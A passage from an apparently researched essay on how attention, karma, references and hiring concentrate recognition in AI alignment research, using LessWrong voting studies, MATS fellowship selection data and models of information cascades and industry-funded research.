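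This is one person's experience, and it may reflect neglect more than favouritism. A moderator said that for a time nobody had been actively adding members or promoting posts. But neglect still favours people with a contact inside if they can get around it. By August 2021 the forum had made it easier for non-members to submit posts directly, though they might have to wait a few days for a decision.

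### How much is an early vote worth?

The example of P and Q assumes that readers judge each post independently once they see it. The early lead matters more if readers are also more likely to upvote something that already has upvotes. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik and colleagues tested this on a social news site by adding a vote to randomly chosen comments. One early upvote made a positive rating 32 percent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average. Other users tended to correct an early downvote, so it had no similar lasting effect. The effect's size depended on the topic and on whether the comment came from a friend.

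Muchnik's result is hard to carry over to LessWrong. The site in the experiment did not make popular comments more visible, but LessWrong does, which should make an early upvote more valuable. Early downvotes may also do more harm, because LessWrong hides posts that fall to −5, so fewer people see them and can correct the score. But some LessWrong users deliberately vote to counteract herding. In a comment on *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), one described voting comments up or down towards the score they seemed to deserve. If a new user's comment deserved 10 points and had 18, this person might strongly downvote it. If enough users voted this way, they would cancel out the advantage of a lucky early upvote.

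In *LW anchoring experiment*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern tested in 2012 whether the first comment on a LessWrong post affected its karma. After publishing a post, the author flipped a coin and used a second account to leave a comment that began either "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason such as "not enough math". Gwern recorded the post's karma a month later. Several other authors had agreed to help, but Gwern lost interest and stopped after about half a year.

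The eight posts with a positive first comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. One very popular post accounted for much of the difference, and without it the positive group averaged 33. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11 percent of the time with the popular post and 20 percent without it, according to a test that makes no assumption about how karma is distributed. Gwern also tried a model that gave far stronger results, but it assumes that karma varies much less from post to post than it actually did.

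The experiment was too small to settle the question. If karma varies as much as it did in Gwern's sample, an experiment would need roughly 150 posts in each group to reliably detect a 25 percent effect. The experiment also tested the effect of comments about voting rather than of votes themselves, since the second account never voted on the posts. Readers downvoted the negative comments to about −6 on average, which may have hidden some of them.

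### Does karma agree with later judgement?

If early luck largely determined a post's karma, karma should be a poor predictor of how people judge the post in the annual review, a year or more later. In the first review, which covered posts from 2018, the correlation between karma and review votes was 0.355. Without one outlier, it was 0.425, so karma accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in review votes.

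Karma and review votes rose together up to about 150 karma, and above that the relationship was much less clear. One user took this as weak evidence of an information cascade among the most popular posts. Others pointed out that LessWrong introduced the choice between normal and strong votes only in June 2018. Before then everyone had to vote at full strength, which could have inflated the scores of popular posts.

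The correlation is also hard to interpret because the two measures are not independent. Reviewers could see who had written each post, and they were more likely to have read the ones with high karma. A preference for famous authors could therefore raise both measures. According to the user who calculated the correlation, people had heavily downvoted the outlier because of who wrote it, which makes it a small example of votes following the author.

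More importantly, the review covers few of the posts that readers might have overlooked. Users wrote 6,264 posts in 2023, and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports that people nominated 662 of them. Of these, 209 received at least one written review and a positive total vote. A good post that nobody opened is unlikely to get that far, so even a perfect correlation among the finalists would not show that the best work gets the most karma.

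Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for later LessWrong reviews. The closest figure comes from the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism community with a similar karma system. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* cites a calculation by Nathan Young, who found a correlation of 0.47 between karma and rank in a review of the previous decade's posts, after adjusting for the growth in karma over time. The same page reports a correlation of about 0.4 between karma and estimated impact, but for only eight posts. These figures are close to LessWrong's and have the same problem, since voters in a review of old posts already know which ones became famous.

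### Names, credentials and scores

None of this evidence isolates the effect of an author's name. *Trust me, I have a Ph.D* (Park, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) came closer, using data from r/science, a very large Reddit community where people post links to peer-reviewed research. Members can display a degree beside their username if they send the moderators proof of it. The study matched posts by users who displayed a degree with posts by users who didn't, based on the topic, wording and readability of the titles and on the users' earlier scores.

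Posts with a visible doctorate scored 188 points more than matched posts, with a standard error of 43, and received 42 more comments. The effect is large for a community where the average post scored 144 and the median post scored 1. Master's degrees appeared to add about 65 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In a smaller and more casual science community on Reddit, a doctorate added only 14 points and lower degrees had no clear effect.

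People with doctorates may also be better at picking interesting research to share, and the wording of a title can't capture that. The results also depended on the choice of controls, and leaving out users' reputations reversed the sign of the effect for master's degrees. Park and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to employers. Still, their study is probably the best existing model for a study of alignment forums.

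LessWrong shows readers less about an author's status than r/science does. Posts and comments show a username but no employer. Hovering over the name brings up the user's karma and a bio, if they have written one. An author's job at Anthropic can influence votes only if readers already know about it, look it up or learn it from the post. Many people on this small forum know each other, so most regular readers may know where an author works.

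### The argument over hiding scores

Alex Turner, who helped develop activation steering, argues in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* that the site's layout makes this worse. Readers see a comment's author, then its karma, then how many people agree with it, all before its text. This makes it difficult for them to form an independent opinion, so their votes are a weaker indication of the comment's value.

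Turner's main proposal was to hide a comment's scores for the first hour, so that one early strong vote could not start a cascade. He also suggested moving names and scores below the text. He accepted that Gwern's experiment was evidence against very strong herding, though he described it as using real votes.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that people need these signals to decide what to read. He estimated that he reads perhaps 10 percent of what he scrolls past, and said that whether a comment has 2 points or 35 matters a great deal to that decision. The site's developers added that a username may be the most important sign of quality and also provides context, for example by showing that a post's author is replying to a critic. Merton made much the same argument about scientists who choose papers by the author's name.

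The moderators also objected that hiding scores would make unfair downvotes harder to correct. One of them often looks for posts and comments that have fallen below zero for no good reason and strongly upvotes them, which is impossible if the scores are hidden. Early downvotes can make a post nearly invisible, so hiding scores might protect some authors from one kind of bad luck but leave them more exposed to unwarranted early downvotes.

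Both sides could be right, because choosing what to read and judging it are separate steps. In Krumme and colleagues' analysis of the parallel music markets, popularity affected which songs people chose but not how they judged them. If LessWrong readers behave the same way, hiding scores would make choosing harder without improving judgement much. If scores also affect judgement, as they did in Muchnik's experiment, the site could show them while people choose what to read and hide them when they vote.

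The discussion moved roughly in that direction. Turner came to favour leaving karma at the top of a comment and putting the agreement score and voting buttons at the bottom. The developers had already put scores at the bottom in a newer feed, which shortens comments so their ends are always visible. A moderator was also becoming more open to a delay for comments on posts, but not for posts themselves, where early votes determine whether anyone sees them.

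Readers reacted differently to the signals. One said that a high score made them more motivated to look for a serious flaw, because a good criticism of a popular post earns more karma. Another hid the signals, found that they hardly wanted to read anything, and turned them back on after about a week. When someone proposed a randomised test, a moderator replied that he had spent hundreds of hours on such tests and learned basically nothing useful. His warning is reasonable for small changes to a website, but Muchnik's team did get a clear answer from a large test.

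### Attention on X

Alignment researchers also compete for attention on X (formerly Twitter). Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, has argued that more people should post on LessWrong instead, which prompted Turner to publish his criticism. The two sites probably favour prominent people in different ways. As Park and colleagues note, social network users often list their employer in their profile, so affiliation is easier to see on X than on LessWrong. An author's existing followers also matter more on X, whereas everyone who opens Latest on LessWrong sees much the same list.

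Popular accounts also share other people's papers. Weissburg and colleagues found that the papers they share get more citations than similar ones, but the study does not show whether the accounts favour company authors. No newer study appears to have tested this for alignment research.

### Comparing karma by affiliation

Nobody appears to have compared the karma of authors at AI companies with that of other authors, although most of the data are public. LessWrong has a public interface for downloading posts, and the site displays each post's karma and number of votes. The Alignment Forum alone had about two thousand posts by August 2021, so there should be enough posts to compare. Someone would have to use bios, papers and personal websites to work out where each author worked at the time of each post.

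A simple comparison of averages would not be enough, because companies may hire people whose posts were already popular. A better analysis would follow the same authors as they move:

log(karma) = author + month + b × company + controls

"Author" is each person's usual level of karma, and "month" allows for changes in the size and habits of the audience. "Company" is 1 if the author worked at an AI company when the post appeared and 0 otherwise. If b were 0.2, posts written at a company would have about 22 percent more karma than the same author's other posts. The controls should include topic, length, number of co-authors, whether the post announces a formal paper, and the author's karma and number of posts before the move. They should exclude karma earned after the move, because the company's name may have increased it. The few posts with zero or negative karma have no logarithm, so the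 analysis should also be run on posts' ranks.

Public data would show whether karma rises after a move, but not why. Two further comparisons would help. One is whether posts from before the move start to gain votes, as in the study by Azoulay and colleagues. This is feasible because the recommendation engine keeps showing people old posts. The other is between votes cast with and without a setting that hides authors' names. *Anonymous merit or public status* proposed making all posts anonymous for some weeks to see how much reputation matters, and a reply suggested this comparison instead. Only LessWrong's staff could make that comparison, and they would have to allow for the possibility that people who hide names have unusual tastes.

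| If company authors get more karma because… | Their new posts after the move | Their posts from before the move | Votes from readers who hide names |
|---|---|---|---|
| companies hire people who already wrote better posts | No jump | No change | Same lead for company authors |
| companies give them better resources | A rise, mainly for posts that report experiments | Little change | Same lead |
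| readers are impressed by the company | A jump on every topic, once the move is known | Some new votes | Smaller lead |
| they were already well known on the forum | No jump | No change | Smaller lead |

Votes from colleagues could also give company authors' posts a lead. If so, the lead should appear within hours of publication, and if the colleagues have unusually powerful votes, it should be larger in karma than in the number of votes. Vote times are not public, so checking the timing would also require LessWrong's help. LessWrong would also need to provide a count of how many people opened each post, which would show whether a company author's post gets more readers or more upvotes per reader.

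## Do training places and jobs go to people who are already recognised?

Applicants who have a referee inside the field have a much better chance of getting a training place in alignment research. At the MATS fellowship in 2026, applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation made a mentor's ranked list more than twice as often as other applicants. But most of the people on those lists had no such referee, and applicants with more kinds of earlier AI safety experience did hardly any better than those with fewer. There is little public evidence on hiring by the AI companies, whose jobs bring resources and an audience that may help later papers get cited.

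### From first course to first job

Many people start with a course or a part-time project. ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering, and SPAR matches beginners with researchers for remote projects. The next step is a full-time fellowship of a few months, followed by a job, a PhD or a grant for independent research. MATS is one of the largest fellowships, and its fellows led more safety papers at three leading conferences than any other organisation's researchers. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS offers 12 weeks with a mentor, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. About three-quarters of fellows stay for a further 6 to 12 months. MATS reports that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security.

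MATS fills its places through what it calls a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors and mentors choose fellows, so people who are already established make the decision at each step. For the winter 2024–25 programme, MATS received 87 mentor applications. Twelve advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy groups and grantmakers rated the applicants out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more and took some who scored between 5 and 7, partly to offset the advisers' biases. It kept the advisers anonymous at first, then named some after a reader objected that outsiders could not check the chain.

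References matter again when fellows look for jobs. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a respected colleague, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Organisations have few senior people to supervise beginners, so a bad hire does them a lot of harm. They also discount ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A safety researcher who has worked with many beginners can say how one compares with the rest.

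MATS chose whom to interview, and it has an interest in the conclusion because its fellowship supplies this kind of reference. If the interviewees are right, though, one early success can easily lead to another, because a fellowship gives a beginner a mentor whose recommendation counts for more with employers who know the mentor's name.

### How many jobs there are

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole field at about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. Sorting its technical organisations by type gives these totals:

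| Employer | Full-time technical workers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies (Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5) | 90 | 15% |
| University groups | about 130 | 22% |
| Government bodies, mainly the UK AI Security Institute | about 50 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, start-ups and independent researchers | about 330 | 55% |

McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations and estimated their headcounts from their websites. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that the center had about 18 technical researchers, not 10. The reader also pointed out that the list omits many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. So the university total is probably too low.

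The company total may be much too low. In the March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. With that figure in place of McAleese's, companies would employ about 40 percent of the field's technical workers instead of 15 percent. But Olson's count leaves "safety" undefined, and it may include policy staff or people who deal with misuse of the companies' products.

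A fuller count from 2026 covers the headcount and spending of every safety organisation its researchers could find. Someone who worked on the count wrote in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* that they expected MATS to publish the results later that year.

### Who got onto the mentors' lists

The best evidence on selection comes from MATS (2026), a set of 31 short analyses dated 10 May. It names no author, but it is an internal evaluation, since it uses MATS's internal application records and advises on the next round. An AI model sorted the references, and a note that a data problem was "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI assistant also did some of the analysis. The written summaries contradict the tables in several places, and the tables are more reliable.

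About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. For the empirical track, which covers experimental work, a model then scored the rest on research skills (50 percent), technical ability (35 percent) and soft skills (15 percent). Applicants whose experience was far from their chosen mentors' topics got only 60 percent of the usual credit for research skills, which favours people already in the field. Roughly the top 600 went on to the final stage, where mentors read references and ranked the applicants they wanted.

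Each applicant could name two referees. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares how often at least one mentor or team of mentors ranked applicants with and without each type of referee:

| Type of referee | Applicants with one | Ranked, with | Ranked, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
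| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| AI or machine-learning industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

The first row somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the group without a safety referee includes 412 people with no recorded referee. Many of them had dropped out early, and mentors ranked only three of them. Leaving them out raises that group's rate from 7.2 to 8.9 percent, so applicants with a safety referee still made the lists 2.2 times as often.

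Even so, 140 of the 189 people on the lists had no referee at a safety organisation. If mentors had ranked applicants with a safety referee at the same 8.9 percent rate as the others, about 22 of them would have made the lists instead of 49. Favouritism towards this group could therefore explain at most roughly 27 of the places on the lists, or about one in seven, and it would explain that many only if the group was no better than the other applicants.

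That assumption is probably wrong, since people usually get a safety referee by doing safety work. MATS also ran a regression on the 791 final-stage applicants in the empirical track, but it included only the number and type of referees, not the applicants' scores, so it can't show whether a safety referee helped when applicants were equally qualified. The table also doesn't show whether company prestige helps, because MATS doesn't explain whether it counted a safety researcher at Anthropic under "AI safety organisation" or "industry".

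### Did references predict good work?

If mentors had lowered their standards for well-connected applicants, those applicants should have done worse than other fellows once they arrived. MATS could check this only for the previous cohort, because the summer 2026 fellows had just started. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* finds that mentors rated the 32 fellows with a safety referee 7.65 out of 10 on average, and the 54 without one 7.31. This gives no sign that mentors had lowered their standards for fellows with a safety referee, but the difference is small and comes from few people.

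MATS reviewers had scored applicants on things like research independence, publication record and motivation. In a group of 59 fellows, these scores explained 18.3 percent of the variation in evaluations, and adding whether a fellow had a safety referee left that figure unchanged. The 40 fellows with a referee from university AI research scored about half a point lower than the rest, although applicants with such referees had a better than average chance of being ranked in 2026. The groups are small, so the half-point difference may be due to chance.

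The evaluations are a limited measure of performance. Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the ratings, so a good general impression probably raises all four. A glowing reference that led a mentor to admit someone may still influence the mentor's ratings a few months later.

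MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds that, in the two cohorts with central review scores, reviewers' scores for publication record contributed most to predicting who would publish after the programme. This fits both explanations, because earlier papers may reflect ability, but they may also have brought co-authors and unfinished projects that made the next paper easier. MATS did not test whether references predicted publication. It also fitted each model to only 21 to 87 fellows and tested it on those same fellows, which makes the models look more accurate than they are.

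### Why good signals look weak among fellows

When a programme uses a signal to select people, that signal predicts less among the people it selects. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose scores on a coding test have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, and a programme takes only the top 5 percent on the test. The people it takes have similar scores, so there is little variation left to explain differences in their performance. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the spread of scores among those admitted as a fraction of the original spread, the correlation among those admitted is

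r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and only the top 5 percent are selected, u is about 0.37 and the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.21. A useful test can therefore look almost useless to someone who studies only the people who passed it.

MATS's own score for applicants to the empirical track shows a similar drop. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the score had an AUC of 0.82 among all the track's applicants but 0.68 among those who reached the final stage. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant ranked by a mentor has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The 0.82 is partly circular, since applicants with low scores rarely got far enough for a mentor to rank them.

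Range restriction may also help explain what MATS calls the "CodeSignal paradox", after a commercial coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* finds that test scores predicted admission in three cohorts with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, but their correlations with mentors' later evaluations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. Fellows who got in despite a low test score probably had other strengths, which would push the correlation down further and could make it negative. MATS recommends using the test less or dropping it. The results show that the test doesn't distinguish good fellows from better ones, but it might still identify the weakest applicants.

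Limited range is less of a problem for references, because 32 of the 86 fellows had a safety referee and 54 did not. But fellows admitted without one may have needed to be stronger in other ways, so the difference of about a third of a point in mentors' evaluations may understate how informative references are for applicants as a whole. The difference could also be too large if the same references impressed the mentors.

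Data on fellows alone can't settle this. MATS could also track rejected applicants, or it could offer some places at random to applicants near the cutoff and compare their later work with the work of those who missed out. The Dutch grant study shows that such a comparison can also measure how much the place itself helps.

### Information and access

Employers have good reason to rely on references, since a mentor who has watched someone do research for three months knows things that a CV doesn't show. This argument resembles Strevens's defence of eminent names. The MATS data are compatible with it, because fellows with safety referees did slightly better than the others.

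Even an accurate reference can sustain an unearned advantage, because only people who have already worked with someone in the field can get one. If one of two equally able beginners happens to get an early project with a known researcher, only that beginner has evidence of their ability to show. A mentor who picks them may be making a sensible decision, but the other beginner still loses out because of earlier luck.

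MATS could measure how much a referee's status matters by hiding referees' names and employers from a random half of its mentors, but still showing them the text of the references. If applicants with safety referees did equally well with both groups, mentors would be responding to what the references described. MATS instead recommends showing mentors more prominently which applicants have a safety referee. This is questionable because MATS itself found that this information did not improve predictions of evaluations beyond central reviewers' scores. The change could give connections more weight without improving the choice of fellows.

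Luck also plays a large part. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that all the application features it tested together explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' evaluations in three successive cohorts. It concludes that precise ranking among the top fifth of applicants is "largely guesswork". MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that the applicant pool grew from 878 to 2,210 over four cohorts. Many of the people MATS turns away are therefore probably as good as some it accepts, like the scientists in Merton's forty-first chair.

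### Does one programme lead to the next?

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that only 80 (12.4 percent) had held an earlier AI safety fellowship. At MATS the figure was 15.1 percent. If advantages accumulated strongly, most fellows should have held one before.

Clay's data cover only people who got in, so they can't show whether having held a fellowship before improved an applicant's chances. If only 3 percent of all applicants had held one, a share of 12.4 percent among successful applicants would be a large advantage. Profiles may also be incomplete, and a fellowship is just one kind of early success. A degree from a famous university or a paper with a well-known co-author could help too.

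MATS's data, which include unsuccessful applicants, also suggest little accumulation of advantage. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counts how many kinds of AI safety experience each applicant reported, such as a course or a research programme. The count barely predicted who would be ranked (AUC 0.525, where 0.5 is chance). It is a crude measure because it treats a weekend course and a year of research as equal. But the result suggests that adding more programmes to a CV does little by itself, and that any accumulation depends more on whom applicants have worked with.

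Applicants' views on AI risk mattered more. MATS asked them to rank AI risks and scored how closely their answers matched a reference ordering. Mentors ranked 15.1 percent of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8 percent of those in the bottom fifth. The question doesn't measure reputation, but it could favour people already in the community, who may find it easier to give the expected answer.

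Rejection does not seem to end people's chances. About a quarter of the 2026 applicants had applied before, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* finds that mentors ranked 15.2 percent of them and 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Among those in the final stage of the empirical track, the figures were 25.9 and 14.6 percent. People may improve between attempts or learn to write better applications. The more promising rejected applicants are probably also more likely to try again, and nobody has counted those who gave up.

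Former fellows credit MATS with both skills and recognition. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS wrote in its summary that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but skills were the most common single answer. The other three answers total 75 mentions, though some people may have given more than one. The survey was voluntary and attracted mostly engaged and successful alumni, who may also be poor judges of why they succeeded.

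### Moves to large companies

The most detailed data on jobs cover AI researchers in general. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to government employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. The top 1 percent of earners in industry made about $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, adjusted for inflation. The top 1 percent in universities made about $301,000 and $392,000 in the same years.

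Among academics under 40, the share moving each year to large, established companies rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent after 2017, while the share moving to other employers stayed at 2.6 percent. The median age of AI researchers in industry also fell, from 39 to 37. Companies were therefore also hiring people without long careers, although a young researcher can already be well known.

The study's categories fit alignment research badly. "Industry" means any employer outside higher education, so it would include a safety nonprofit. A company counts as established only if it is at least 20 years old and has at least 1,000 employees, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the increase may reflect its move into the established category. The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

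Researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65 percent fewer papers a year than similar researchers who moved between universities. A company job may bring more attention to each paper but leave a researcher with fewer papers to get credit for. Akcigit and colleagues did not test whether companies preferred researchers who were already highly cited.

### Hiring by the AI companies

No AI company appears to have published data on who applies for its alignment jobs and whom it rejects. The interviews by MATS suggest that hiring differs by role. Companies tend to hire their existing engineers, who know the company's systems, for jobs putting safety methods into products. Outsiders have a better chance at research roles, especially if they have expertise in a specific area, such as testing language models.

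Records of former fellows don't reliably show how many are hired by AI companies. The MATS alumni survey lists between 50 and 100 percent of fellows as being at a "frontier lab", depending on the cohort, but it doesn't define the term. Its written summary gives 50 to 80 percent or more as the share working at any AI safety organisation, so the "frontier lab" figures can't be used to estimate company hiring. By contrast, a separate MATS review of fellows who stayed on after its spring 2024 programme found that most wanted to work at a frontier company, but found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and had done so about five months later.

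Clay estimated that roughly 30 of the 647 fellows worked at frontier companies outside their safety teams, but gave no figure for the safety teams. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists which fellowships lead to which companies as an open question. MATS has mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so it could compare how often those companies hire fellows mentored by their staff with how often they hire fellows with similar scores who had other mentors. A higher rate for the first group would suggest that contact with company staff helps, though fellows who want company jobs may also be more likely to choose company mentors.

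## How can concentrated attention look like agreement on the evidence?

When many alignment researchers endorse the same claim, an outsider may reasonably treat their agreement as evidence that it is true. But their agreement is much weaker evidence if they have followed one another, as may happen when they read the same few authors, learn from the same mentors and apply for the same jobs.

Suppose a reader puts the odds that a claim is true at 1 to 4, a 20 percent chance. Ten researchers then endorse it, and each is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. If they judged it independently, each endorsement doubles the odds, so all ten multiply them by 2^10, or 1,024, and raise them to 256 to 1. If nine of the researchers copied the first, they would have done so whether or not the claim was true, so only the first endorsement counts and the odds rise to just 1 to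 2.

Partial copying also destroys most of the evidence. Suppose researchers who judge for themselves endorse 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones, but the other nine each copy the first endorsement half the time. Each of the nine then endorses a true claim 90 percent of the time and a false one 70 percent of the time, so each of their endorsements multiplies the odds by only 9/7. All ten endorsements together raise the odds to about 5 to 1. Someone who sees only a list of ten names can't tell whether the odds should be 256 to 1, 5 to 1 or 1 to 2.

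### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that an information cascade, in which people copy one another, can start even when everyone reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in.

Their model applies easily to research. Readers decide one after another whether to endorse a method that is equally likely to work or fail. Each reader has private evidence, such as a quick test, that is right 60 percent of the time. They see earlier readers' decisions but not the evidence behind them.

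The first reader follows their own evidence, so the second can work out what that evidence was. If the second reader's evidence agrees with it, the second reader makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the second reader tosses a coin.

If the first two readers both endorse the method, the third knows that the first had favourable evidence and that the second probably did too. Even if the third reader's own evidence is unfavourable, there is still a 53 percent chance that the method works. The third reader therefore endorses it whatever their own evidence, and the fourth reader learns nothing from that choice. This leaves the fourth in the same position as the third, so they make the same choice, as does everyone after them.

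If the method does not in fact work, the first reader endorses it with probability 0.4. The second then endorses it if their evidence is also misleading (0.4), or if their evidence is right but the coin goes the wrong way (0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3). The chance that both endorse it is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. By the same reasoning, the chance that both reject it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. In the remaining 24 percent of cases they disagree, and the third reader starts again as if nobody had gone before. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

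0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48) ≈ 0.37

After ten readers, the chance that a cascade has started is more than 99.9 percent. A cascade is right 63 percent of the time, however many people join it, barely better than one reader alone. If 101 readers instead judged the method without seeing one another's choices and then voted, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. Better evidence helps, but even when each reader's evidence is right 80 percent of the time, a wrong cascade still forms in 14 percent of cases.

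A respected first reader can leave later readers worse off. If the first reader's evidence is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second reader ignores their own evidence and follows the first, so the cascade rests on one person's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that everyone from the third reader onward would be better off if the first reader were slightly less reliable than the rest, because the second reader would then use their own evidence. They expect the success of a scientific theory to depend on the reputation of its early supporters, since even physicists can't carefully check the evidence for every major theory.

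### How well the model fits science

In the basic model, people see only one another's decisions, but scientists publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) compare the two situations in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. If people can see all the earlier evidence, it keeps accumulating and the group eventually settles on the right answer, which often doesn't happen if they can see only decisions. A field whose members read one another's papers closely should therefore be much less likely to settle on a wrong answer than the model suggests.

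But researchers can read only a small part of the literature, and for the rest they often rely on signs such as a citation count, a karma score or the fact that a respected group has adopted a method. These signs show what others decided but not why, and they are cruder than they need to be. The 1992 paper cites a result by In Ho Lee that people generally converge on the right answer if they can choose from a continuous range of actions instead of just yes or no. A researcher who says "I'm 55 percent confident" tells others much more than one who simply cites a paper approvingly.

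There is evidence that people outside science behave as the model predicts, even when the stakes are high. The 2021 review describes a study by Juanjuan Zhang of patients waiting for kidney transplants, who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. It also describes field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information.

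Cascades break easily because so little evidence supports them. In the model, even after thousands of people have joined, one piece of public evidence slightly weaker than a single reader's private evidence is enough to make people use their own judgement again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when each signal is right 75 percent of the time and no public evidence is released, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81 percent of the time. This rises to 86 percent with an average of one public release per thousand people, and to 98 percent with ten. A few well-publicised independent tests of a popular method could therefore be more useful than hundreds of additional papers that assume it works.

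### Honest researchers with the same blind spots

Researchers can also judge a claim independently and still make the same mistake. Suppose five groups test a method. The two famous groups find that it works, and the three obscure ones find that it doesn't. A hundred readers who each carefully study only the two famous groups' papers will probably all conclude that the method works. They didn't copy each other, but they all relied on the same unrepresentative sample. Newcomers who learn the field from those papers will start with the same view and teach it to others.

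Shared tools can also make it look as though researchers agree on the evidence. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) gives an example from chemistry. A research group reported that an iron salt could drive a useful reaction, but retracted the result after others couldn't reproduce it. The reaction had depended on tiny traces of other metals in the reagent. The chemists had been honest and competent, and anyone who bought the same impure reagent could have "confirmed" their finding.

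Alignment researchers similarly share software, test questions and publicly available models. Suppose a popular test has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that makes a method look successful whether or not it works. Then even if the method doesn't work, there is at least a 10 percent chance that every group using the test will report success. Their agreement can therefore multiply the odds that the method works by at most 10, however many groups there are. A reader who starts with odds of 1 to 4 should go no higher than 2.5 to 1 based on that test alone.

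### When funders choose among methods

Money can also shift a field's conclusions without changing any researcher's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown suggested that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but warned that the drugs could endanger patients. Lown's group tested whether patients on the drugs survived, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, tested whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks.

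Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker test. Morganroth had favoured it before working with the companies and did not change his view afterwards. With company money, these researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their test became the standard, even among researchers the companies did not fund. When another early supporter, Robert Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people.

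Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to check that this could happen without any bias in how researchers reason. Twenty simulated researchers test a drug. Patients do well 45 percent of the time with the drug and 50 percent of the time without it. The researchers use different methods, some of which make the drug look better than it is. They share their results and update their beliefs correctly. Now and then one leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of an existing researcher. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to adopt that researcher's method.

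The company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods make the drug look good. This makes the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding makes this worse. The funding works by giving those methods more data and more students. It has no effect if everyone starts with the same method, because the company then has no methods to choose between.

In the simulation, a public agency that funded the most productive researchers made the imbalance worse, because company money had made the company's favoured researchers more productive. The agency helped only when it ignored work that companies had paid for. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could do this, since researchers often fail to disclose their funding properly. In their own version of the model, the company has to learn by trial and error which researchers produce favourable results,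 and it still shifts the consensus. Funding some researchers at random largely counteracted this shift.

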